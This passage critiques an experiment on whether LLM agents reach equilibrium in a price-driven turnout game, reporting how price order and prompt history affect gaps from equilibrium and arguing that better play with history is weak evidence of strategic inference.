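Each agent knew the price and its own value, which was between 0 and 49. A higher β makes the decision depend more on what others do. In equilibrium, turnout depends only on the current price, so the order of past prices should not matter. The experimenters therefore used the same six prices in different orders. Prices rose, fell, or alternated between high and low in swings that narrowed or widened.

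The table gives the typical gap between actual and equilibrium turnout, in people out of 50, for β = 0.25.

| Order of prices | No history in the prompt | Last three rounds in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| Narrowing swings | 15.9 | 7.3 |
| Widening swings | 17.2 | 3.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of history largely disappears without a clear trend, which suggests that the models extrapolate. Their results only partly support this conclusion. With narrowing swings and β = 0.75, three rounds of history reduced the gap only from 18.7 to 14.2. But with widening swings and β = 0.25, history removed about four-fifths of the gap, almost as much as with rising prices.

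The column without history is also puzzling. These agents saw only the current price, so the order of the prices should have made no difference, yet the gap ranged from 6.2 to 17.2. With 50 agents, chance is unlikely to explain this range. Some other difference between the conditions may have affected the results.

Using history is also not necessarily a failure to reason. Past prices are irrelevant only if everyone plays the equilibrium and knows that everyone else does. When given no history, these agents did not play the equilibrium, so a Bayesian unsure how the others would behave should have learned from past turnout.

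The agents' response to price better shows how far they reasoned about one another. The experimenters rescaled prices so that a one-point increase always lowers equilibrium turnout by 10 people. If agents considered the price but ignored its effect on others, turnout would fall by 10 × (1 − β), which is 2.5 people at β = 0.75. If each agent also expected the others to respond in that simple way, turnout would fall by about 4.4. In separate decisions without history, it fell by 3.9, so the agents took some account of one another, but their response was well below the equilibrium drop of 10.

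With three rounds of history and rising prices, the response increased to 8.3 people. An agent could achieve this by learning how turnout had varied with price, without forming a hypothesis about any other player's strategy. Better play after seeing past rounds is therefore weak evidence that a model is doing the inference PS-BR requires.
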